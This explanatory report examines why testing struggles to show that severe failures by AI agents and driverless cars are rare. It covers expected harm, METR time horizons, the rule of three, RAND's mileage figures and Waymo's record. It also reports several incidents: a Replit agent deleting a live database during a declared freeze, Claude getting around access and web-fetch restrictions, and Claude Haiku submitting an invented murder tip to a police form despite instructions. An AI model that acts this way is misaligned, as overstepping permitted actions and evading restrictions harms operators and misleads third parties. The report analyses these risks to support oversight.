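# Deploying autonomy first where tasks are easy but failures are severe: what testing can show and what can replace it

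## How task difficulty and harm severity come apart

An AI agent is a computer system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, filling in forms, editing files and moving money. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning which actions it may take without a person's approval. Organisations seldom grant autonomy all at once. They usually start with the tasks the agent nearly always gets right.

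A success rate measures only how often an agent fails, but anyone about to remove the human check also needs to know how bad the failures are. An agent may do a job correctly 99,999 times in 100,000 and permanently delete records the other time. Testing can measure the success rate with little effort, but it is a poor way to learn that disasters are rare enough, because rare events seldom occur during a test.

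Engineers working on driverless cars faced this problem years before capable software agents existed. They calculated how many miles a car would have to drive without a fatal crash to provide evidence about its fatal crash rate, and it was usually more than anyone could drive before release. The same calculation applies to agents doing easy tasks where failures are severe, and it limits how far testing alone can justify letting them act unsupervised.

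### Difficulty, severity, exposure and failure rate

Task difficulty is how much skill a task demands, and we measure it by how often a system or a person completes the task correctly. Difficulty therefore depends on who or what is doing the task. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a computer. Recognizing that a flooded road is unsafe to drive on has proved harder for self-driving cars than for human drivers.

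Harm severity is how much damage a single failure does, regardless of how likely it is. In everyday use, "risky" can refer to both damage and probability, but this report treats them separately. Severity depends a good deal on whether anyone can repair the damage. Irreversible actions, such as paying money into a stranger's account, deleting a file that has no backup, or publishing a secret, have effects that nobody can undo after noticing them.

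Exposure is the amount of use that a failure count covers, such as miles driven, agent runs or irreversible actions taken. The failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure. An agent has separate failure rates for leaving the job unfinished, doing it wrongly in a way that somebody catches, and destroying something on the way, and these rates can differ by factors of thousands.

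With these terms the expected harm from a task is a product:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

When a task can fail in several ways, its expected harm is the sum of these products, one for each kind of failure. Difficulty affects only the failure rate, not the other two terms, so two equally difficult tasks can differ in expected harm by any factor.

Safety engineers have long used an idea close to expected harm. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in settings such as power grids and communication networks, adopts the usual engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and argues that an agent needs more than high task performance to meet it. But expected harm treats a thousand losses of $1,000 as equal to one loss of $1 million, which is reasonable for a large bank but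 not for a small firm that the single loss would bankrupt. When one failure could ruin those it affects, expected harm understates the case for caution.

### Two tasks compared

Suppose a company uses one agent to repair faults in its software and another to pay invoices. The figures here are invented but plausible. The repair agent works on a copy of the code, and an engineer reads every repair before it goes live. It fails on 30% of its runs, and each failure costs about $50 of the engineer's time. The engineer then discards the failed repair. Paying an invoice is far easier, and the payment agent sends money to the wrong account only once in 100,000 runs, but each error permanently loses $20,000 on average.

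| | Repairing software | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per run | 0.3 | 0.00001 |
| Exposure (runs a year) | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected failures a year | 3,000 | 100 |
| Severity of one failure | $50 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $150,000 | $2,000,000 |

The payment agent is 30,000 times more reliable but does about thirteen times as much harm, so anyone ranking the two tasks by success rate would give autonomy to the payment agent first.

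The payment agent's higher total expected harm depends on volume as well as severity. Its expected harm per run is 20 cents, against $15 for the repair agent, so its yearly total exceeds the repair agent's only above 750,000 payments. A small firm that pays 10,000 invoices a year could expect one misdirected payment in ten years and might reasonably accept that risk. The same agent, performing equally well, can therefore be a good candidate for autonomy at that firm and a bad one at a firm that makes many more payments.

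Ten million runs is a realistic amount of exposure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A failure with a rate of one in 100,000 would occur about 4,800 times in that many runs.

The table also understates the payment agent's risk because it includes only one kind of failure. A second, for example, might be that once in 10 million payments the agent misreads an instruction that covers a whole batch, and the company loses $50 million. This failure is a hundred times rarer than the misdirected payment, but it adds an expected $50 million a year, which is nearly all of the task's expected harm. It is also hard to detect. If the failures are independent, there is about a 37% chance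 of a year without one, and the company's records for that year would look the same as if the fault did not exist. A trial of 100,000 payments before release would have a 1% chance of exposing it.

The repair agent's failures, by contrast, are predictable. There will be about 3,000, give or take a hundred, and everyone involved will know about them by the end of the first week.

### What capability scores measure

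Nearly all published scores for AI agents measure difficulty. The best known is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and times them. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task took a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. In March 2025 the 50% horizon of the best public models was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that since then, public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development have been improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

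METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long anyone can leave it alone. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work safely on its own for ten hours. An agent fails about half the time on tasks at its horizon.

Could one read a low failure rate off the same curve, by moving to shorter and easier tasks? The attempt is instructive. METR's curve is logistic, which means that the chance of success on a task of length t is

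p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread on such results, lists METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix k at about 0.8. The curve then gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. For one failure in a million it gives roughly a third of a millisecond, and there is no such thing as a task that takes a person a third of a millisecond.

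The extrapolation is absurd, and METR does not make it. METR does not report a horizon even at 99%. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that the result would depend heavily on choices of method and on a few faulty tasks. A full evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs, so a failure that occurs once in a million runs would show up in about one evaluation in a thousand.

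Another problem is that a logistic curve approaches certain success as tasks get shorter, so it leaves no room for failures unrelated to length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a steady relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 2-minute task was hardly any easier for the systems tested than a 30-minute one. Very rare failures on easy tasks lie beyond the range where anyone has fitted a curve.

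METR's scoring does not record how much harm a run does. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a program can check, which is the right choice for measuring skill. But a run in which the agent gives up harmlessly and a run in which it deletes everything it can access both count as failures, and a run that meets the criteria but does damage elsewhere may well count as a success.

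Capability still matters for safety. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to lengthen along much the same trend as the 50% horizon, and if that is right, better models will make fewer mistakes caused by lack of skill. But many severe failures have other causes, and a more skilled agent is also better at completing tasks in ways nobody wanted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish a model's capabilities, meaning what it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. They expect propensities to matter more as models improve, because lack of ability will less often prevent dangerous behaviour.

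### Where severe failures in easy work come from

#### Permissions

Deleting a database takes one short command. A beginner can type it, and the damage depends entirely on which database the command reaches.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing, but it ran a command that emptied the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it by restoring an earlier version, but neither he nor the agent had known this was possible when the command ran.

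After its agent deleted live data, Replit announced that it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This would put live data out of the agent's reach, so the same mistake would set a developer back only a few minutes, even though the agent would be no more skilled or obedient.

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, so only the agent's database permissions limited what it could do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. The tasks did not call for these workarounds, and they did little damage, but they show that a restriction an agent can get around is a poor basis for estimating severity. Asked about earlier incidents, Kok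 Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, similarly told Fortune (2026) that what needs governing is the authorities an AI holds and "which actions require approval".

#### Unusual cases inside routine tasks

People judge a task to be easy by its typical case, but an autonomous system has to handle every case, including unusual ones that aren't flagged as unusual.

Driverless cars provide the longest record of this. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, estimates that about 95% of autonomous vehicles' accidents and disengagements (moments when the automated system stops driving) happen in situations that are routine for human drivers. "These are not challenging situations whatsoever," Liu said in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026).

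The 95% figure is an expert's round number from an interview, and most disengagements hurt nobody. If 99% of driving is routine, a 95% share still means that a routine mile is about five times less likely to produce a mishap than a hard one. As with the payment agent, the routine cases produce nearly all the mishaps because there are so many of them. A company that tested its cars only at difficult junctions would be testing where the fewest mishaps occur.

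On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then moved about 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned underneath. Pulling over after a collision is easy and nearly always right, but a human driver would probably have stopped immediately in this case, as Zipper remarks. Stopping would have taken no special skill, only knowing that someone was under the car. Cruise paid the victim a settlement of roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

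Deleting duplicate customer records is routine work for an office agent, but two records that look like duplicates may belong to a father and son with the same name and address. The test set will contain thousands of real duplicates and perhaps no such pair.

#### Volume and identical copies

A software fault can cause far more mistakes than a clerk who misunderstands an instruction, because software works faster and repeats the mistake on every machine that has the fault.

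The standard example of an easy task with severe consequences predates today's agents. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, switched on new software for routing customers' orders to stock exchanges. Order routing is among the most routine tasks in finance. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied the new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The signal that started the new function on those seven started a long-disused function on the eighth. The old function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into millions of new ones. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. Staff trying to stop the losses removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers,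 which caused the same fault on all eight.

Each of those trades was small, ordinary and valid. One wrong order would have lost perhaps a hundred dollars. The severity of the fault was that amount multiplied by the number of orders the system could send before a person stopped it, and losses grew by roughly $10 million a minute.

Identical copies of a system can fail at the same time, and some harms grow faster than the number of failures. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many of the robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped in place when the traffic lights went dark. One stopped car would have been a nuisance, but a large number stopping at once blocked major intersections across the city. Human drivers would have reacted in different ways, and most would have edged across. The expected-harm formula can handle this only if it treats the fleet-wide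 event as one failure and uses the severity of the whole event, because multiplying the harm from one stopped car by the number of cars gives too low an answer.

#### People stop checking what usually works

A human reviewer can in principle catch an agent's rare bad actions, but becomes more likely to miss them as the agent gets better at the task. A reviewer who checks 200 of the payment agent's payments a day sees about 50,000 a year, and will meet one misdirected payment every two years. Approving every payment unread would be faster and still right 99.999% of the time, so the reviewer has little reason to read carefully. The repair agent's task is harder, so the engineer who reviews its work sees a bad repair several times a day and has good reason to stay alert.

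Experiments support this. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers supervise an automated monitoring system while doing other work. Those whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel whose only job was to watch. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and named Uber's inadequate supervision of its drivers' complacency as a contributing cause. At Knight Capital, automated systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but staff did not generally read messages of that type when they arrived.

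With agents, the check is often missing from the start because nobody could read so many runs as they happen. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned in an automated test to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders and had a form for tips. The model used the form to submit an invented eyewitness account of a real killing. Its instructions prohibited destructive submissions, according to the headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

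Filling in a web form is easy, and the run was a success if judged by task completion. Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the submission in its own logs on September 28, ten weeks later. Anthropic informed the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the submission until then. They found it among the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator.

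Anthropic rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That fairly describes what happened, but it is weaker evidence about severity than it sounds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that safety depends on outcomes, which depend on the surroundings as well as the model's output. In this case, the surroundings included a spam label. Without that label, the same false account might have led a detective to spend weeks on a witness who did not exist, or to go looking for whoever the account described.

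## How many failure-free trials show that a failure is rare

The payment agent in the invented example sends one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account. In practice, nobody would know that rate beforehand, so the company would have to estimate it from a trial. The best possible result is no failures, so the arithmetic starts with that case.

### The rule of three

Suppose every payment has the same chance p of going wrong, and that payments go wrong independently of one another. One payment then goes right with probability 1 − p, and n payments all go right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would be very lucky. Statisticians conventionally reject any p that would give the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest p they cannot reject is the 95% upper bound, which solves

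(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For another confidence level C, the right-hand side becomes 1 − C. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of clean trials that puts the upper bound at p:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is −2.996, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p. So n is about 3/p, and after n clean trials the upper bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. To show that at most one payment in 100,000 goes wrong, the company needs about 300,000 payments without an error. The batch error happens once in ten million payments, and to show that it is no more common than that, the company needs about 30 million payments without one, or three years of its business.

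The rule is a standard tool in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for judging drug safety, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Engineers also use it for critical software. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, tabulates it by powers of ten. Showing that the failure probability is below 10^−x takes 3 × 10^x failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^x at 99%. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore makes the trial about half again as long, while showing that a failure is ten times rarer makes it ten times longer.

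An agent that fails more often than once in 100,000 payments has less than a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 of them without a failure. The 95% is therefore the minimum chance that the test catches such an agent. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how many of the agents tested were good. For example, if a company tests only bad agents, every agent that passes will be bad.

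### Why the upper bound makes a poor estimate

After 100,000 clean payments, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If we treat that bound as the actual rate, ten million payments a year at $20,000 per failure give an expected loss of $6 million a year, even though the agent has not lost any money. The same bound applied to batch errors at $50 million each gives $15 billion. That figure is not believable, because it depends only on how short the trial was and how much a failure would cost.

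*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that erring on that side out of caution can backfire when the bound is used in a prediction or a decision. Suppose a clerk has a well-measured error rate of 2 in 100,000. Comparing that with the agent's bound of 3 in 100,000 favours the clerk, even though the agent made no errors over a stretch in which the clerk would have made about two. The comparison puts whichever option has the shorter record at a disadvantage.

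Adding upper bounds together also overstates risk. Suppose a process has three steps, and each step has run 300 times without failing. Each step has an upper bound of 1%, so the whole process seems to have a bound of 3%. But the whole process has also run 300 times without failing, which gives it a bound of 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that, in general, combining such bounds compounds their pessimism beyond the stated 5%. The rule of three is best used only to find which failure rates a clean record excludes.

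### When something does fail

With many trials and a small p, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. If m = np is the average number of failures in a trial of that length, the chance of exactly k failures is e^(−m) m^k / k!. The upper bound after k failures comes from the value of m at which k or fewer would have had a 5% chance:

- no failures: e^(−m) = 0.05, so m = 3.00 and the bound is 3.0/n
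- one failure: e^(−m) (1 + m) = 0.05, so m = 4.74 and the bound is 4.7/n
- two failures: e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, so m = 6.30 and the bound is 6.3/n

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by 58%, which is less than people tend to expect. A trial 58% longer with one failure gives the same bound as the original trial with none.

Allowing for a failure or two is often wise, because the shortest possible test can fail good agents. An agent that misdirects one payment in a million has a tenth of the error rate the company allows, yet it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300,000 payments and so failing a test that allows no errors. If the company plans 474,000 payments and tolerates one error, the same agent passes 92% of the time, while an agent right at the limit still passes only 5% of the time.

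The company has to choose the rule for passing before testing starts. A tester who plans 300,000 error-free trials, but extends the run to 474,000 after one error and to 630,000 after a second, gives a bad agent three chances to pass. An agent whose error rate is right at the limit would pass about 9% of the time, nearly double the stated 5%.

Developers usually fix a fault when they find it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nothing in the earlier record limits how bad the new fault might be. A conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair. On that view, after an error on payment 299,000, the company has to discard almost the whole trial.

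In some trials, researchers expect failures even before they start. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, researchers planned for 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases, so they added a comparison group of patients who did not take the drug. Tests of driverless cars also need a comparison, because some crashes are expected and the useful question is whether driverless cars crash less than other cars.

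### How far driverless cars would have to drive

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's self-driving test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. By the rule of three, this record ruled out only rates above 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate. The cars also had two injury crashes, which put the upper bound for that rate at 6.3 divided by 1.3 million, or about 480 per 100 million miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. On injuries, the cars might therefore have been several times as dangerous as human drivers, or somewhat safer.

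In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked out how many miles would be enough. They asked the question in three ways, using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads as their benchmark.

The least demanding goal is to put the upper bound on the cars' death rate at the human rate. By the formula above, this takes 275 million miles without a death at 95% confidence, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in 12.5 years. At 99% confidence, the distance is about 420 million miles. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, it is about 64 million, but a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

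Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock next ask how far they must drive to measure the rate to within 20%. If x deaths occur in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 √x / n either side, which as a share of the estimate is 1.96/√x. Setting that share equal to the desired precision δ gives

x = (1.96 / δ)²

For δ = 0.2, x is 96. At the human rate, a fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to cause 96 deaths.

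Policymakers mostly want to know whether the cars are safer than people. A test of this starts from the null hypothesis that the cars are no safer, and rejects it only if their record would be unlikely if that were true. A Type I error is a false positive, in which the data suggest that the cars are safer when they aren't. A Type II error is a false negative, in which the cars are safer but the data fail to show it, and people go on dying in crashes that the cars would have avoided. The power of the test is the probability of avoiding a Type II error when the cars are safer by a stated amount.

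Suppose the cars' true rate, λ, is 20% below the human rate H. If the test only has to limit Type I errors to 5%, the formula gives about 5 billion miles. That distance puts the expected result exactly on the pass mark, so the cars would miss it half the time, and the power is only 50%. For 80% power the formula needs another term:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The value 1.645 limits the Type I error rate to 5%, and 0.842 limits the Type II error rate to 20%. If λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 11.3 billion miles, which the 100 cars would take 518 years to drive.

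Kalra and Paddock give the same answers for injuries and for crashes of all kinds. The times assume the same fleet of 100 cars.

| Miles needed to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
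| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| a rate 20% lower, at 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Every column uses the same calculation, regardless of how severe the failure is. A failure-free record has to cover the distance in which human drivers would have had three failures. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes 96 failures, and showing a 20% improvement takes about 99. The columns differ only in how many miles this requires. Crashes are 174 times as common as deaths, so they require 1/174 as many miles. A developer with 100 cars could therefore have shown before release that crashes were rare, but not that deaths were.

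A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would kill about 99 people before it had driven far enough to demonstrate the difference. Human drivers would have killed 124 over the same distance.

### Large improvements and small counts

Twenty per cent is a modest ambition for a car that is never drunk or tired. If A is the improvement as a fraction, the formula for deaths at 80% power reduces to

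n = 567 million miles × (1 − A) / A²

Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Showing a 50% improvement takes 1.1 billion miles, and showing an 80% improvement takes 177 million.

That last figure, 177 million miles, can't be right, because it is shorter than the 275 million miles that a car needs even if it never kills anyone. Over 177 million miles, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would cause 1.93 deaths on average, and the probability that it would cause none is e^(−1.93), or about 14%. Even a record with no deaths over that distance therefore couldn't meet the 5% standard.

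The formula fails because it approximates the Poisson distribution with a normal (bell-shaped) one. Kalra and Paddock say this approximation is for cases with more than 30 expected failures, and they suggest an exact interval for smaller numbers. Their formula gives fewer than 30 expected deaths once the improvement passes about 31%, but their charts extend to 90%. With an 80% improvement, the expected number of deaths in 177 million miles is 0.4.

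An exact test is easy to work out by hand. Choose the largest number of deaths that will still count as a pass, find the distance at which a fleet at the human rate would pass only 5% of the time, and then see how often the safer fleet would pass over the same distance. For cars with a death rate 80% below the human one:

- Pass only with no deaths. Human drivers would have to average 3.00 deaths, which takes 275 million miles. The safer fleet averages 0.60 and passes with probability e^(−0.60), or 55%.
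- Pass with at most one death. The human average has to be 4.74, which takes 435 million miles. The safer fleet averages 0.95 and passes 75% of the time.
- Pass with at most two deaths. The human average has to be 6.30, which takes 578 million miles. The safer fleet averages 1.26 and passes 87% of the time.

The shortest test with at least 80% power is therefore about 580 million miles, more than three times what the approximation gives. Repeating the calculation for other improvements shows where the approximation becomes inaccurate.

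| Reduction in the death rate | Normal approximation | Deaths expected over that distance | Exact test | Most deaths that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | 99 | about 13 billion miles | about 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion miles | 6 | 1.8 billion miles | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million miles | 0.4 | 578 million miles | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million miles | 0.08 | 435 million miles | 1 |

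Showing that a fleet cuts deaths by 80% would take less than a twentieth of the miles needed to show a 20% cut. That is still 580 million miles, which would take the 100 test cars 26 years to drive.

### Which human drivers, and how much better

All these distances depend on the choice of benchmark. The figure of 1.09 covers every motor vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the average. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994, so a car that matched that year's drivers would have been 59% worse than the drivers of 2013. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as a known constant, which they admit is generous. Treating it as an uncertain estimate would require more miles.

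Under-reporting makes the comparison harder for injuries and crashes. One estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles by including unreported crashes. By that estimate, a company that compares every crash its cars have with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers will make its cars' relative crash rate look about twice as high as it is.

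Companies are more likely to err in the other direction. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) observes that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing their cars' driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. A baseline that is too high makes the cars look better and shortens the test.

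Testers also choose how much improvement to demand. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the cars are no more than some small margin worse than people. Drug trials often use this design. The null hypothesis becomes that the cars are worse by at least the margin, so the gap in the formula widens from H − λ to H plus the margin, minus λ. With a margin of 10%, cars that are really 20% safer would need about 5 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion. Cars exactly as safe as people could pass a superiority test only by luck, but they could pass a non-inferiority test with about 57 billion miles of driving.

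The drawback is that society has to accept the margin. If every vehicle in the country were 10% worse than human drivers were in 2013, about 3,300 more people would die each year. Someone who expects the cars to improve quickly might accept that risk for a while, but that decision can't be made from the statistics alone.

### The same argument in aviation

RAND's figures made the argument famous, but Butler and Finelli of NASA had made it about aircraft software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight-control program allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli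 remark that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Littlewood gives the civil aviation requirement as one in a billion per hour, which is ten times looser. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one copy.

Butler and Finelli also set up their hypothesis test the opposite way from RAND's. Their null hypothesis is that the program is good enough, and rejecting it takes evidence that the program isn't. The 5% limit on Type I errors therefore restricts the chance of rejecting a sound program, which harms the manufacturer, whereas in RAND's test it restricts the chance of putting a dangerous car on the road. The danger to passengers in the NASA test comes from Type II errors, which a short test hardly limits. If the engineers stop at the first failure and hold the manufacturer's risk to 5%, a program ten times worse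 than the requirement has about a 60% chance of passing. Waiting for three failures cuts that to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A finding of "no significant evidence of danger" is therefore weak unless the test's power is reported with it.

Reliability growth models are meant to shorten testing by using what engineers learn from debugging. Engineers plot how the failure rate falls as developers remove each bug, then extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth, and the points lay roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The aircraft requirement works out to about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But developers have to see the 23rd bug before they can repair it, and at ten inputs a second that would take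 340,000 years. The times for the other five programs were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Debugging would therefore shorten testing but still leave it impossibly long, even if the straight line held over more than eleven orders of magnitude, which nobody could check.

Testing first finds the bugs that cause the most frequent failures. As testing goes on, each remaining bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. In one command system, total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the average interval between failures at that point. By the 130th failure it was 70 times the interval reached by then, so testing time had grown faster than reliability.

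Some systems can be tested in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. They add that somebody has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. Nuclear protection software comes close to this case, because it acts only when a reactor is in trouble and its reliability targets are less extreme. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands takes 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the software at Sizewell B, a British power station.

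In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took a different approach to aircraft, asking how much a period of safe operation should add to the confidence that engineers had before it began. They showed that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. If an evaluator starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t / (t + s), which is one half when s equals t. For the payment agent, a trial of 100,000 payments without a failure gives a 50% chance that the next 100,000 will also be free of failures. The chance of completing a year's work, ten million payments, without a failure is about 1%.

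Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the flying an airliner does before certification adds almost no support to a claim of one accident in a billion hours. People's confidence in such a claim rested on other grounds, which Littlewood and Strigini did not think supported it either. Strigini and other colleagues later applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Even when developers were given credit for earlier evidence, the required mileage remained prohibitive under every set of starting assumptions that the paper compares.

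### More cars, sooner

Derek Jones, a writer on software engineering, thinks RAND's figure of 400 years is "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), replying in the same mailing-list discussion, says that Jones is answering a different question. RAND wanted to know what could justify letting the cars operate on a mass scale, and 100,000 cars on public roads is already a mass scale. Similarly, aviation regulators can see in retrospect that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but they have to judge a new type before it has a record.

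A payment agent would process 300,000 payments in eleven days of ordinary business, so here too exposure is easy to get once the system is in use. But those payments are real, and if the failure rate is as high as the company fears, a live trial long enough to reveal it has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure, however rare the failure is. A misdirected payment would cost the company $20,000 and a batch error $50 million, while the equivalent failure in a trial of cars would kill someone.

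## What 271 million driverless miles have and have not shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Kalra and Paddock's least demanding goal was 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far, but they had been in two fatal crashes by then, and a third followed in August. The record is long enough to show that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but still too short to show the same for fatal crashes.

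### The results by severity

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

| Through June 2026 | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
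|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated as if the human rate were exact, and account only for chance in Waymo's count. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.77 serious crashes, three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.62, three or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate. Three crashes are enough to show a large difference because human drivers would have had so many more.

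Waymo's published intervals also allow for chance in the human crash count, but this hardly changes them. If both groups crashed at the same rate, Waymo's share of all crashes should match its share of all miles, and a binomial calculation shows how much the two shares could differ by chance. Waymo ran this calculation on an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, varying the number of human miles. Above 100 million human miles, the interval barely changed because nearly all the uncertainty came from the count of 34 Waymo crashes.

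Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars had none there. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having none. In Austin, the expected number is 3.6, and the chance of having no serious crashes is about 3%. In Atlanta, the expected number is 1.9 and the chance is 15%, so Atlanta's result is weak evidence on its own.

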